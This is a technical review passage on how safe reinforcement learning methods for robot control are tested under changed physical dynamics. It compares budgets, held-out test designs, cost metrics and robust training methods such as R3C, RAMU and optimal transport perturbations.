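Mankowitz and colleagues set each budget so that an agent could both meet it and do the task. The budget was an average cost of 0.115 per step on the cart-pole and 0.1 on the walker, close to Queeney and Benosman's 10%. On the quadruped it was 0.7, so the robot can have its joints outside their limits 70% of the time and still satisfy the constraint. This loose budget also limits how badly the quadruped can fail. Since the cost never exceeds 1 per step, the quadruped can go over budget by at most 0.3, compared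 with 0.9 for the walker.

Queeney and Benosman fixed the budget and adjusted the coefficient. In the nominal environment, they trained one agent with CRPO, the safe learning method on which they built every method in their comparison, and another with MPO, which does not use the constraint. They tested coefficients of 0.15, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30, and for each task chose the strictest one at which CRPO still earned as much reward as MPO. No coefficient achieved this on the two running tasks, so they chose the one with the smallest reward gap, which for both tasks was 0.30, the loosest of the four.

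This procedure ensures that the tasks are solvable. It also selects tasks in which an agent can be safe with little or no loss of reward, at least before the dynamics change. A method that becomes more cautious may therefore lose less reward here than under a stricter limit, where caution reduces reward from the start.

### Held-out for which method?

The same set of tests can be harder for one method than for another because methods differ in what they train on. *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) distinguishes interpolation, where the test parameters are similar to those in training, from extrapolation, where they are different.

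If interpolation simply means testing between the smallest and largest training values, then 16 of the 55 test values in Mankowitz and colleagues' design are interpolation for the robust agents, and the other 39 are extrapolation. All 55 are extrapolation for the ordinary constrained agent, which trained only in the nominal environment. For example, a slider damping of 1.8 lies between two values the robust agents trained with, but it is 1,800 times the only value the ordinary agent trained with.

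The environments are held out in that none of the test values appears in the training sets, but the two training values, 1.7 and 1.9, are in the middle of the test range of 1.0 to 2.6. As Mankowitz and colleagues note, researchers commonly pick both sets by hand, and practitioners often know enough about a system to choose sensible training values. Still, these training values give the robust agents a strong hint about where the tests will be. If the robust agents do better than the ordinary agent, part of the difference may come from the hint and the rest from how they use it.

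Queeney and Benosman tested the value of such hints directly by including two versions of domain randomization, which trains an agent across many simulator settings. One version drew its training settings from the middle half of each test range: pole lengths from 0.875 to 1.125, torso lengths from 0.20 to 0.40, and densities from 750 to 1,250. The out-of-distribution version instead varied pole mass from 0.05 to 0.15 on the cart-pole and contact friction on the other two robots, so the nominal environment was the only one it shared with the test.

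In the version with the matching parameter, the agent has trained on about half of the test range. An overall score of 75% could therefore mean that it was safe in three quarters of the environments both inside and outside its training range, or that it was safe in all of those inside and only half of those outside. These two results have very different implications for using the agent on a new machine. Queeney and colleagues found signs of the second pattern on the two running tasks, where the agent did not reliably stay within budget outside its training range. The two versions correspond to a designer who knows exactly what will change and one who guesses wrong, and most real designers are probably somewhere in between.

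RobustRLlib has a smaller overlap between training and test settings. On Hopper and the two other walking and running robots, domain randomization trains agents with gravity, body dimensions and motor strength between 0.9 and 1.1 times normal. The Q1 tests use 0.9 and 1.1, the ends of that range, so only the Q2 to Q4 tests fall outside it.

In the drawer task, all fourteen settings are outside the ranges that the randomized methods trained on. Surface friction on the robot, for example, varies from 0.8 to 1.25 in training and is 0.4 or 1.8 in the test. Commands are up to two steps late in training and three or four steps late in the test. While one quantity is outside its training range, the others keep varying within theirs. Agents trained with that variation therefore face one new difficulty at a time, but RAMU, the method Queeney and Benosman introduced, and the ordinary agent face several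 at once because they trained only in the nominal environment.

The safety test for the G1 humanoid is less demanding for the methods that train with variation, because its settings overlap with their training range. The test measures how often the robot stays upright with command delays of 20 to 80 milliseconds, and the listed training range is 20 to 60 milliseconds. Chen and colleagues state that they did not hold these settings out from training.

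A test can also be easier than training. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a robust agent for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, that trained with a perturbation of size 2.0 and kept its highest cost below the limit when tested at 1.5. For a comparison agent trained without perturbation, the same test was harsher than training. The result shows that the robust agent can handle changes smaller than those in its training, but not whether it can handle larger ones.

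### Tuning on the test environments

Test environments can influence a method even if the agent never trains in them. Most robust methods have a setting that controls how much change to prepare for. If it is too low, the policy goes over budget after a small change, and if it is too high, the policy gives up reward for unnecessary protection. A researcher who picks the setting based on results in the test environments is using information about how large the changes will be, which is not available for a robot whose future wear is unknown.

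Random error also inflates the best result. Suppose four settings would each keep a policy safe in 70% of environments, but the measured figures have a random error with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The best of the four will then show about 75% on average. A researcher who reports that figure overstates the method's safety by about 5 points, while the figure for a competing method with only one setting is not inflated this way.

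Queeney and Benosman avoided this problem when choosing safety coefficients, since they used only rewards from training in the nominal environment. But they chose RAMU's main setting, ε, using results from perturbed environments, which appear to be the same ones as in the main comparison. This setting is the average percentage by which the method alters the movements it observes in training to imitate different dynamics. They tried 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% on the walker's and quadruped's running tasks. Higher values kept costs down more reliably but reduced reward. They chose 10% because it satisfied the constraint well without losing much reward.

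The effect on the results is probably small, because one choice among four values, applied to all five tasks, leaves little room to fit the details of any test. But the walking tasks vary the same parameters as the running tasks, so only the cart-pole results are clearly independent of the choice. The way ε was chosen also weakens the paper's claim that RAMU had no specific knowledge of the test disturbances, since the people who set ε seem to have had some, even though the agent itself had none.

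The same kind of adjustment can affect a competing method. Queeney and colleagues first ran adversarial training with its default setting, in which the adversary intervenes 10% of the time. This earned less reward in the test environments than ordinary safe learning, so they also tried 5%. Reward rose, but the share of cases within budget fell from 88% to 82%. They report both versions, so readers can see how much the results depend on the setting. The earlier paper reported only the 5% version. For their own method, they used perturbations averaging 2% and did not explain how they chose that figure.

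A cleaner procedure would choose the settings on one group of environments and report results on another, for example by varying pole mass for tuning and pole length for testing. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu, 2023) recommends a similar separation for seeds, because it found that the best settings can depend strongly on the seeds used to choose them.

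Separating the environments does not help much if the tuning relies on only a few runs. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports simulations of 10,000 experiments in which researchers choose settings on some of six environments and then report results on all six. The conclusions varied more between experiments when the choice was based on only three seeds. Choosing on four of the six environments required so many seeds that it saved no computation. The simulations with subsets used 100 seeds for each setting. Queeney and Benosman needed about a day on one graphics processor to train five seeds of one method on one task, so at that rate 100 seeds would take about 20 days for each setting.

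## How is constraint satisfaction reported across environments?

A sweep produces a total cost for every episode of every policy in every environment. In Queeney and Benosman's design, each method has 25 policies (five seeds on each of five tasks), and each policy runs for ten episodes at every test value. With 20 test values per task, that would be 5,000 costs per method. Researchers have to reduce these to a few numbers for a table, and their choice of summary can determine which method looks safer.

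### The measures and their formulas

In the formulas below, C_i is the total cost of episode i, J_e and R_e are a policy's average cost and average return over its episodes in environment e, B is the budget, and E is the number of environments.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Mean cost | (1/E) Σ_e J_e |
| Cost relative to a baseline | (1/E) Σ_e (J_e / J_e of the baseline method) |
| Overshoot in one environment | max(0, J_e − B) |
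| Penalized return in one environment | R_e − 1000 × max(0, J_e − B), with J_e and B as costs per step |
| Percentage safe | Share of cases in which J_e ≤ B |
| Share of episodes within budget | Share of episodes in which C_i ≤ B |
| Worst-environment cost | Largest J_e among the environments tested |
| Cost curve | J_e plotted against the parameter that changes |

Mean cost across environments is the simplest summary, but low costs in easy environments can offset high costs in hard ones. It also mixes different kinds of violation, such as a cart leaving its range and a joint moving too fast.

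Queeney and Benosman report relative cost. They divide a method's cost by the average cost of the ordinary safe agent in the same task and environment, then average these ratios. This puts easy and hard tasks on a common scale, but it doesn't show whether a method met the budget. With a budget of 100, a method that lowers the cost from 400 to 200 has a ratio of 0.5 but is still over budget, while one that raises it from 10 to 30 has a ratio of 3 but is within budget. RAMU's relative cost of 0.51 means it had about half the ordinary safe agent's cost on average, which could be above or below the budget.

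Mankowitz and colleagues use overshoot, which counts only the cost above the budget. This fits the CMDP, in which an agent gains nothing by lowering its cost further once it is within budget. However, overshoot is zero both for a policy with no violations and for one exactly at the budget, so it does not show how much margin a policy has or whether the policy is more cautious than it needs to be. On a walker task with altered thigh lengths, the robust agents' costs ended up well below the budget, and Mankowitz and colleagues could see this only because they plotted the cost itself.

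The reported overshoot also depends on whether it is calculated before or after averaging across environments. Suppose the cost limit is 100 and a policy costs 50 in one environment and 150 in another. Its average cost is 100, so the overshoot of the mean is zero. Calculating the overshoot in each environment first gives 0 and 50, with a mean of 25. The mean overshoot is never smaller than the overshoot of the mean, and only the mean overshoot reflects every environment in which the policy exceeds the limit.

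Penalized return combines return and overshoot in one score. Mankowitz and colleagues weighted overshoot by 1,000 to trade the two off equally. In an episode of 1,000 steps, each violation above the budget adds 0.001 to the overshoot and so removes one point from the score, which is the most reward the agent can earn in a step.

That weight is arbitrary, since nothing about a robot's joints makes a violation equivalent to exactly one step of good walking. A policy with a return of 900 and 200 excess violations and a policy with a return of 700 that stays within budget both score 700. Ray and colleagues' objection to penalties in training applies here too, but an arbitrary weight does less harm in evaluation than in training, because readers can work out the overshoot if a paper also reports the plain return, as this one does.

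Worst-environment cost is the closest match to what robust methods try to control. Queeney and colleagues, like Mankowitz and colleagues, state the robust safety constraint as

sup J_c(π, p) ≤ B, over all dynamics p in the uncertainty set,

where "sup" means the highest value that the cost reaches or approaches. A test covers only some of the possible dynamics, so the true worst cost may lie between two test values or outside the range. Adding environments to a test can only raise the measured worst cost, so this figure is comparable between papers only if they test the same environments.

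Plotting cost against pole length is the most informative way to report constraint satisfaction. With the budget drawn as a horizontal line, the plot shows the pole length at which a method goes over budget and whether the cost rises gradually or jumps. However, published curves usually average five policies trained with different seeds. If four policies each have a cost of 50 and the fifth has a cost of 400, the average of 120 puts the curve above the budget line even though four of the five policies are safe.

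The widths of the shaded bands around the curves also can't be compared directly between the two papers. Queeney and Benosman shade half a standard error (a measure of the uncertainty in an average), while Queeney and colleagues, in a later paper, shade a whole one. The same results would therefore have a band twice as wide in the later paper.

### The same results, opposite rankings

Suppose two methods run on the cart-pole with five pole lengths and a budget of 100. Each produces one policy, with these average costs:

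| | Shortest pole | Short | Medium | Long | Longest pole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 300 |
| Method B | 105 | 105 | 105 | 105 | 105 |

The measures disagree about which is safer:

| Measure | Method A | Method B | Looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage safe | 80% | 0% | A |
| Mean cost | 120 | 105 | B |
| Mean overshoot | 40 | 5 | B |
| Worst-environment cost | 300 | 105 | B |

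Penalized return also depends on the task reward. In episodes of 1,000 steps, the mean overshoots lower A's return by 40 points and B's by 5. If both methods have a return of 800, B scores higher, with 795 against 760. If A has a return of 850 instead, it scores 810 and ranks above B, although its costs are the same.

Relative cost makes each method look worse than the other when the other is the baseline. With B as the baseline, A's ratios average 1.14, so A's cost appears 14% higher than B's. With A as the baseline, B's ratios average 1.22, so B's cost appears 22% higher than A's. This happens because an average of ratios gives a lot of weight to environments where the baseline's cost is low. B's cost is 1.75 times A's with the shortest pole, which counts for more than the much larger difference in violations with the longest one. Even when a table uses the same baseline for every method,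 the order of two other methods can depend on which baseline the researchers picked.

The choice between A and B depends on how the budget was set. If a part fails or a regulator steps in after 100 violations, then B never meets the limit, and A meets it with all but the longest pole. A would be the better choice for a machine that will never carry a pole that long. If 100 was just chosen as a round number, the difference between 100 and 105 violations hardly matters, but 300 could be serious.

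Budgets in these benchmarks are closer to the second case. Mankowitz and colleagues chose theirs to keep the tasks solvable, and the budget of 100 in the other two papers has no stated connection to what a robot can withstand. The percentage safe is very sensitive to the budget. If the budget were 110 instead of 100, B would go from 0% safe to 100% safe and A would stay at 80%. Researchers could address this by reporting the percentage at several budgets, which requires no further training or testing.

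Percentage safe and mean overshoot are more useful together than alone, because dividing the mean overshoot by the share of cases that fail gives the average excess when a policy fails. A fails in only 20% of cases, but its average excess in those cases is 40 / 0.2 = 200. B fails in every case, with an average excess of 5 / 1 = 5.

### What "80% safe" can mean

When a method is trained with several seeds, a percentage can refer to policies, environments, or policy-environment pairs. For example, testing five policies on five pole lengths gives 25 pairs. In each of the three patterns below, 20 of those pairs are safe, or 80%.

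| Pattern | Policies safe at every length | Lengths at which every policy is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Each policy fails at a different length | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Every policy fails with the longest pole | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| One policy fails at every length | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The remedy for constraint violations depends on which policies fail and at which pole lengths. If every policy fails with the longest pole, an engineer can avoid that pole or include it in training. If one policy fails at every length, the problem is unreliable training, and the engineer can train several policies and reject the bad one after a short test. If each policy fails at a different length, a remedy is harder to find, because avoiding one length is not enough and no policy is safe at every length.

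The "% Safe" column in Queeney and Benosman is ambiguous. The caption describes the percentage of policies that satisfy the constraint "across all tasks and test environments", which could mean that a policy counts only if it is safe in every environment. But the text says that RAMU satisfied the constraint in 80% of test environments, which suggests that each environment is counted separately.

The constraint satisfaction percentages most likely count policy–environment pairs, which would fit both the figures and the caption. They cannot count whole policies, because each method has 25 policies and every percentage would then be a multiple of 4. RAMU's 80% meets that condition, but the column also contains 51%, 55%, 74% and 82%. A count of environments, using the average cost of the five seeds in each, could produce these figures, but the caption refers to policies. Queeney and colleagues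 print the same column with a similar caption and refer in the text to "test cases", which also suggests pairs.

The 80% figure therefore means that anywhere from none to 20 of the 25 RAMU policies could have been safe throughout the test. If more than 20 were, more than 80% of the pairs would be safe, assuming that every task has the same number of test values or the same weight in the average. Bar charts for each task narrow the range a little, and the cost curves show which pole lengths and torso sizes lead to constraint violations, but neither shows whether the same seed fails repeatedly.

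### Average cost or safe episodes?

All the measures so far, except the share of episodes within budget, are based on a policy's average cost in an environment, which can hide a very bad episode. In Tetteh and Fleming's example, a policy has no violations in nine episodes and 900 in the tenth, so its average cost is 90. With a budget of 100, it passes and has an overshoot of zero, even though it spent 90% of one episode in violation. The share of episodes within budget is 90%, which at least shows that something went wrong.

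The usual CMDP constraint limits only the expected total cost. One of the stricter definitions in the survey by Wachi and colleagues requires every episode to stay within budget. Leaving out discounting, it is

P[Σ_t c_t ≤ B] = 1,

where c_t is the cost at step t and P is a probability. The share of episodes within budget estimates this probability. A designer who can tolerate a few bad episodes could require 0.95 or 0.99 instead of 1.

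A limit on the average cost usually gives only a little protection against bad episodes. Costs are never negative, so by Markov's inequality, the share of episodes with a cost of at least B cannot exceed the average cost divided by B. With a budget of 100, up to 90% of episodes could reach the budget if the average is 90, and up to 10% could if the average is 10. A designer who wants at least 90% of episodes to stay below 100 could therefore train with a limit of 10 on the average cost, but this will often reduce reward a lot because the bound is based on the worst possible distribution of costs.

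Wachi and colleagues describe a similar bound for constraints on the chance of ever entering an unsafe state. That chance is at most the expected number of steps in unsafe states. If a policy averages 0.05 such steps per episode, no more than 5% of its episodes can include an unsafe step. If the average is 100, the bound is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1.

The share of episodes within budget is the better measure when harm depends on what happens in a single episode. For example, a motor might burn out after too long at high torque, and later safe episodes would not repair it. The same applies when different people bear the risk in different episodes, because a safe run in one home does not help someone harmed in another. If even one violation is unacceptable, the relevant figure is the share of episodes with no violations.

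Expected cost is the better measure when harm accumulates. If each violation wears a gearbox by about the same amount, the total wear over many episodes matters more to the owner than whether the violations come in one episode or ten. Expected cost also reflects how far an episode goes over budget. Suppose a policy has 101 violations in each of six episodes and none in the other four. Only 40% of its episodes are within a budget of 100, but the rest exceed it by just one violation, and the average is about 61.

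Counting safe episodes may also be unfair to the many methods that train on expected cost. If the cost limit is 100, an agent with an average cost of 99 satisfies the constraint it was trained on, even if half its episodes exceed the limit. The number of safe episodes may be exactly what a user needs to know, but a low score then reflects the choice of constraint as much as the training method.

This mismatch affects the drawer task of Chen and colleagues. They constrain expected total cost but report the share of episodes with a cost below 20. A policy with an average cost of exactly 20, and episodes split evenly above and below it, would meet the constraint but score about 50%. SPiDR-PPO, a safe method that adds extra cost where its models of the dynamics disagree, kept the cost below 20 in 84% of episodes. Its average cost could be above or below 20, depending on how high the cost was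 in the other 16%.

The 84% also combines results from fourteen changed settings. A policy could reach it by failing in about one episode in six in every setting, or by being safe in nearly every episode in twelve settings and in almost none in the other two. Chen and colleagues plot the results separately for each factor, which helps distinguish these cases.

### Safety and success in the same episode

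A robot that does not move is often perfectly safe, so safety results need to be reported alongside task performance. Chen and colleagues report both for the drawer task, where a PPO agent trained with domain randomization performed as well as SPiDR-PPO, with 99.6% success at opening the drawer, but none of its episodes stayed within the cost budget.

Separate percentages for success and for staying within budget may not show how often a policy does both in the same episode. If a policy succeeds in a share s of episodes and stays within budget in a share b of the same episodes, the share in which it does both lies between s + b − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of s and b. For SPiDR-PPO, this share must be between 83.6% and 84%. For a policy with 50% on each measure, it could be anywhere from 0%, where the policy stays within budget only when it fails to open the drawer,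 to 50%.

Chen and colleagues test performance and safety separately on the G1 humanoid. They measure performance as the return in five settings outside the training range, and safety as the share of episodes in which the robot stays upright with delayed commands. High scores on both do not show that the robot walks well and stays upright under the same conditions. Researchers could avoid this problem by reporting the share of episodes that are both successful and safe, which they can calculate from the episodes they already have.

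### Discounted in training, undiscounted in the test

The cost measured in the test may differ from the one the agent tries to limit in training. Mankowitz et al. and Queeney and Benosman both write the training constraint as a limit on discounted cost, Σ_t γ^t c_t, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. In the test, every violation counts equally, whenever it occurs in the episode.

With γ = 0.99, total cost and discounted cost can rank policies in opposite orders. One cart-pole policy might violate the constraint at each of the first 50 steps, while it swings the pole up, and never afterwards. Its total cost is 50 and its discounted cost is 39.5. Another might have no violations for 500 steps and then violate the constraint at each of the remaining 500. Its total cost is 500, but its discounted cost is only about 0.65, because each violation that late adds less than 0.01.

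If violations are spread evenly over a 1,000-step episode, a total of 100 corresponds to a discounted cost of about 10. A policy with 50 early violations would exceed a discounted limit of 10 but stay within a limit of 100 on the total, whereas a policy with 500 late violations would do the opposite.

Violations late in an episode can still affect training. The agents in Queeney and Benosman learn from a store of past steps from all parts of an episode. At each update, the algorithm estimates the discounted future cost from each step in a sample and compares the average with the budget. Steps from the second half of the bad policy's episodes would have estimates close to 100, so they would raise the average. This average is roughly the cost per step divided by 1 − γ, so a budget of 10 for it works much like a budget of 100 for the episode total.

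The papers do not explain the conversion, and the printed budgets make little sense as limits on discounted cost. As the previous section showed, a discounted budget of 100 has no effect when γ = 0.99. The budget of 0.115 that Mankowitz and colleagues use on the cart-pole would be too strict, because a single violation at the first step would exceed it. The code presumably rescales the cost or the budget, so anyone who tries to reproduce the results from the formulas alone could train agents with a very different limit.

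In the drawer task, Chen and colleagues discount cost much more strongly in both robust safe methods, using a discount factor of 0.9. A violation 22 steps ahead then counts only a tenth as much as an immediate one. The robot acts 60 times a second, so 22 steps take less than 0.4 seconds, while an episode lasts up to 8 seconds. If an action led to a joint-limit violation two seconds later, the violation would add almost nothing to the discounted cost when the robot chose that action, but it would count in full in the test, which includes cost from the whole episode.

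### What a full report would contain

Judging a method's safety requires its cost and return in the nominal environment, since a policy already over budget there did not fail because of the changed dynamics. It also requires the cost at each test value, the share of policies within budget at each value, and the number within budget at all values. Mean overshoot and worst-environment cost show how serious the failures are, and the share of episodes within budget shows whether the averages hide bad episodes. The report should state the budget in the unit used for the test and explain how the training constraint relates to it.

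The main results of the four papers cover different parts of this list.

| | Mankowitz and colleagues | Queeney and Benosman | Queeney and colleagues | Chen and colleagues, drawer task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main safety figure | Mean overshoot | Percentage safe; relative cost | Percentage safe; relative cost | Share of episodes within budget |
| Performance figure | Return; penalized return | Relative return | Relative return | Share of episodes in which the drawer opens |
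| Results by environment | Bar charts for three held-out values per task | Cost curves for every method | Cost curves for every method | Plots for each factor |
| Worst-environment cost | Not given | Readable from the curves, as an average over seeds | Readable from the curves, as an average over seeds | Not given |
| Policies safe at every test value | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |

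Mankowitz and colleagues average their main figures over all six tasks and all the held-out environments, so a mean overshoot of 0.10 could be a small excess everywhere or a large one in a few places. Their bar charts give more detail by drawing the penalized return over the return, with a gap between the two equal to 1000 times the overshoot. They also plot overshoot against perturbation size for an ordinary constrained agent, but not for every method in the comparison.

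The two papers with cost curves come closest to a full report. Their curves show the nominal cost, the point where each method goes over budget, and roughly how high the cost goes. Queeney and Benosman give the endpoints of each test range but not how many values they tested in between, so the number of cases behind "80% safe" is unclear. Queeney and colleagues also report the share of training time that the agents spent within budget in the nominal environment. For the ordinary safe agent this was 97%, compared with 51% of cases in the perturbed tests, which suggests that the changed dynamics caused most of its failures in those tests. However, the 97% covers all of training, so it does not show how many of the final policies were safe.

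Reporting has not become steadily more complete since 2020. Of the four papers, only the one by Chen and colleagues counts safe episodes in its main results, but it does not give the average cost, so its results are hard to compare with those of the earlier papers. Without the underlying data, readers cannot convert a mean overshoot into a percentage safe, or a percentage safe into a share of safe episodes.

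Publishing those data would be easy. A file with one row per episode, listing the method, task, seed, parameter value, return and total cost, is enough to calculate every measure described here for any budget. For the six methods that Queeney and Benosman compare, 20 test values per task would give only 30,000 rows. Others can regenerate the results from their published code, but training all six methods on all five tasks would take about 30 days on one graphics processor.

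## How do training methods try to stay safe when the dynamics change?

A designer who does not know exactly how a machine will change can write down a set of possible dynamics, the uncertainty set P, and look for a policy that is safe under all of them. Mankowitz and colleagues express this as the robust constrained problem:

maximise inf J_r(π, p) over all p in P, subject to sup J_c(π, p) ≤ B over all p in P,

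where "inf" is the counterpart of "sup", the lowest value that the expected reward reaches or approaches. Suppose P contains a normal pole, a long pole and a heavy pole, and the budget is 100. A policy that costs 40, 60 and 120 with these poles fails the constraint, however high its return. Among the policies that pass, the best is the one with the highest return on its worst pole.

The worst dynamics for reward need not be the worst for cost. For example, a pole too heavy to lift might give the lowest return, while a slightly lighter one might send the cart out of its range most often. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) identifies this mismatch as one reason the problem is hard. Mankowitz and colleagues also define a simpler version that maximises reward in the nominal environment and uses the worst case only for cost. This version suits machines on which a change in dynamics is likely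 to affect safety much more than performance.

The designer also has to choose the size of the set P. A larger set gives more protection but usually lowers reward, and if the set is too large, there may be no safe policy.

### Worst dynamics at every step

Most of these methods assume that the uncertainty set is rectangular, which means that it has a separate set of possible dynamics for each state and action:

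P = × P_{s,a}, with one factor for every pair (s, a).

The worst dynamics can then be chosen independently in each state. On the cart-pole, the pole could be heavy while it swings outward, light a moment later, and heavy again, whereas a real pole has one mass throughout the episode. With two possible masses, there are only two real cart-poles, but there are 2^1000 possible sequences of masses over 1,000 steps. A policy that is safe against all of these sequences is also safe with either fixed mass, but it may give up reward to guard against sequences that cannot occur.

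Researchers accept this because it makes the calculation manageable. Let V_c(s) be the expected discounted cost from state s onwards, and Q_c(s, a) the same quantity when the agent starts with action a. With a rectangular set, the worst-case cost satisfies

Q_c(s, a) = c(s, a) + γ sup E[V_c(s')], over all p in P_{s,a},

so an algorithm can look for the worst case one step at a time. Without rectangularity, computing the worst case is NP-hard in general, as *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* notes, so no efficient method is known that works for every such set.

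One compromise is to use s-rectangular sets, which *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) also allows. These sets keep different states independent but can link the dynamics of different actions in the same state. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), a long introduction to the subject, covers several non-rectangular sets. One of them, called "Lightning Does Not Strike Twice", limits how many departures from the nominal dynamics can occur.

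### Training in more varied environments

Domain randomization is probably the easiest method to add to an existing training program. At the start of each episode, the simulator draws its physical parameters, ξ, from a chosen range and keeps them fixed until the episode ends. The agent then solves

maximise E_ξ[J_r(π, p_ξ)] subject to E_ξ[J_c(π, p_ξ)] ≤ B,

where E_ξ is the average over the range. Every episode therefore uses physics that a real machine could have, which is not true of a rectangular worst case.

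Randomized training constrains only the average cost across simulators, so low costs with short poles can offset high costs with long ones, just as they can in a test that reports mean cost. A policy may therefore meet the budget in training and still be unsafe with every long pole. This averaging is one of two reasons As and colleagues give for why randomized training can underestimate the cost on a real machine. The other is that every simulator in the range may be wrong in the same way.

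According to *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026), domain randomization over a wider range covers larger errors in the simulator, but it makes learning harder and can make the policy more conservative. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) describes another option, a 2017 method called EPOpt, which optimizes the conditional value at risk, the average performance over only the worst share of the simulators. With a share of 100%, this is ordinary domain randomization, and as the share shrinks, it approaches optimizing for the worst case.

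Action-adversarial training needs only one simulator setting, but adds an opponent. The version that Queeney and Benosman use works as follows. At each step, the simulator carries out the agent's action with probability 1 − α and the adversary's action with probability α. The adversary learns which actions lead to the highest future cost, and the agent learns to keep the cost within budget in spite of them. The agent in effect trains with the dynamics

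(1 − α) p(s' | s, a) + α p(s' | s, a_adv),

which has the same form as a randomly faulty motor. At α = 0.05, the adversary controls about 50 steps in an episode of 1,000.

The adversary can apply only forces that the motors can produce, so it cannot make a pole heavier. But it can push the cart outward just when the agent needs to brake. An agent trained against these pushes learns to keep a larger safety margin, which may also help with a heavier pole. The drawback is that the adversary causes actual safety violations during training, which could damage a real robot.

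*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also trains an agent against an adversary, using the speed-limit tasks in Safety-Gymnasium. The adversary tries either to make the agent break the safety constraint or to stop it from completing the task.

### Changing the next state instead

The remaining training methods leave the agent in its nominal environment and alter what it learns from the data. An ordinary safe agent has a critic, a neural network that estimates future cost. After each action, the agent stores the cost c and the next state s'. It later adjusts its estimate Q_c(s, a) towards the target

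c + γ V_c(s').

A robust method can replace s' in this formula with a worse next state, so that risky actions get a higher estimated cost than they would in the nominal environment.

#### R3C

R3C, short for Robust Return Robust Constraint, is the method of Mankowitz and colleagues. At each step, the simulator computes the next state in the nominal environment and under each of the three settings in the training set. R3C uses the worst of these in its targets:

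cost: c + γ max_i V_c(s'_i)

reward: r + γ min_i V_r(s'_i),

where i runs over all the computed next states.

Training then shifts the policy toward actions with a high Q_r − λ Q_c. The weight λ rises when the worst-case cost estimate is above B and falls when it is below. Mankowitz and colleagues also tried a soft-robust variant, which averages the reward values over these next states but keeps the maximum for cost.

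R3C simulates only one step at a time under the perturbed dynamics, then continues from the nominal next state. The agent therefore never trains on a whole episode with a heavy pole, and it may have little data on the states that only a heavy pole would lead to. Its critic has to estimate the cost of those states by generalising from others.

The weight λ raises a more theoretical problem. In an ordinary CMDP, if some policy stays strictly below the budget, a suitable weight on cost turns the constrained problem into an unconstrained one with the same best value. This property, strong duality, is the usual justification for Lagrangian methods, but it may fail when the agent has to consider the worst case. Changing the policy can also change which dynamics are worst. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* describes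 an earlier heuristic that ignored this dependence, so its updates did not follow the true gradient of the worst-case value. Mankowitz and colleagues prove that the R3C estimates converge for a fixed policy and a fixed λ, but this doesn't show that full training finds the best safe policy.

#### RAMU

RAMU, or Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty, creates its alternative next states by arithmetic, so it needs no extra simulators. Queeney and Benosman take each recorded movement from s to s' and change it to

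s + (s' − s)(1 + x),

where x is a random number between −2ε and 2ε, drawn separately for each reading in the state. With their setting of ε = 0.10, each reading changes by up to 20% more or less than it did in the data. If braking slows the cart from 1.50 to 1.42 metres per second in one step, x = −0.2 gives a speed of 1.436 instead, as though the brakes were 20% weaker.

For each recorded step, RAMU draws five such next states, sorts them from the highest estimated cost to the lowest, and takes a weighted average. The weights are

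w_i = g(i/5) − g((i − 1)/5), with g(u) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(u) + 0.75),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This choice of g is known as the Wang transform and comes from insurance pricing. The weights work out to about 0.46, 0.23, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.06, so the worst of the five next states counts for nearly half. For reward, RAMU sorts in the opposite direction and gives the largest weight to the lowest value.

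These changes do not represent any particular physical fault. Because x differs between readings, the cart's position might change by more than usual while its speed changes by less. The formula also does not alter a reading that stayed the same in the data, so it cannot simulate a gust of wind that moves a stationary cart. However, the designer does not have to guess which part of the machine will change.

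#### One target by hand

Suppose the critic estimates future discounted costs of 20, 12, 10, 8 and 5 for five possible next states. The discount factor γ is 0.99, and the current step has no violation, so its cost c is 0.

| Rule | Calculation | Next-state value | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (20 + 12 + 10 + 8 + 5) / 5 | 11.0 | 10.9 |
| RAMU's weights | 0.46×20 + 0.23×12 + 0.15×10 + 0.10×8 + 0.06×5 | 14.6 | 14.5 |
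| Worst value, as in R3C | max(20, 12, 10, 8, 5) | 20.0 | 19.8 |

The choice of rule can change what the agent does next. Queeney and Benosman build RAMU on CRPO, which updates the policy to earn more reward if the estimated cost is within budget and to lower the cost if not. Suppose the estimates look like this across all sampled states, and the limit on discounted cost is 12. Under the mean, the agent would keep pursuing reward, but under either of the other rules it would start to reduce cost.

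The rules also respond differently to more samples. The maximum over 50 random next states will usually be higher than the maximum over five, so an agent that used it would become more cautious just from drawing more samples. RAMU's weights adjust to the number of samples. The worst sample gets a weight of about 0.10 when there are 50, instead of 0.46 when there are five, and the weighted average approaches a fixed value as the number grows. R3C doesn't have this problem because its alternatives come from a fixed set of simulator settings.

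#### Optimal Transport Perturbations

Queeney and colleagues use the same kind of change as RAMU but learn it instead of drawing it at random. Their method, Optimal Transport Perturbations, replaces x with the output of a neural network, δ(s, a, s'). One network learns the changes that most increase the estimated cost, and another learns the changes that most reduce the estimated reward. The cost network solves

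maximise E[V_c(s + (s' − s)(1 + δ))] subject to E[‖δ‖²] ≤ n ε²,

where n is the number of readings in the state, and ε is 0.02. At each update, the algorithm draws stored steps, improves the two networks, uses their altered next states in the targets for the critics, and then updates the policy.

The method is named after its uncertainty set, which contains all dynamics within a certain optimal transport cost of the nominal dynamics. The optimal transport cost between two probability distributions is the least total effort needed to move the probability in one until it matches the other. Queeney and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, finding the worst dynamics in this set is the same as finding the worst way to shift each next state, which is much easier for a neural network to do.

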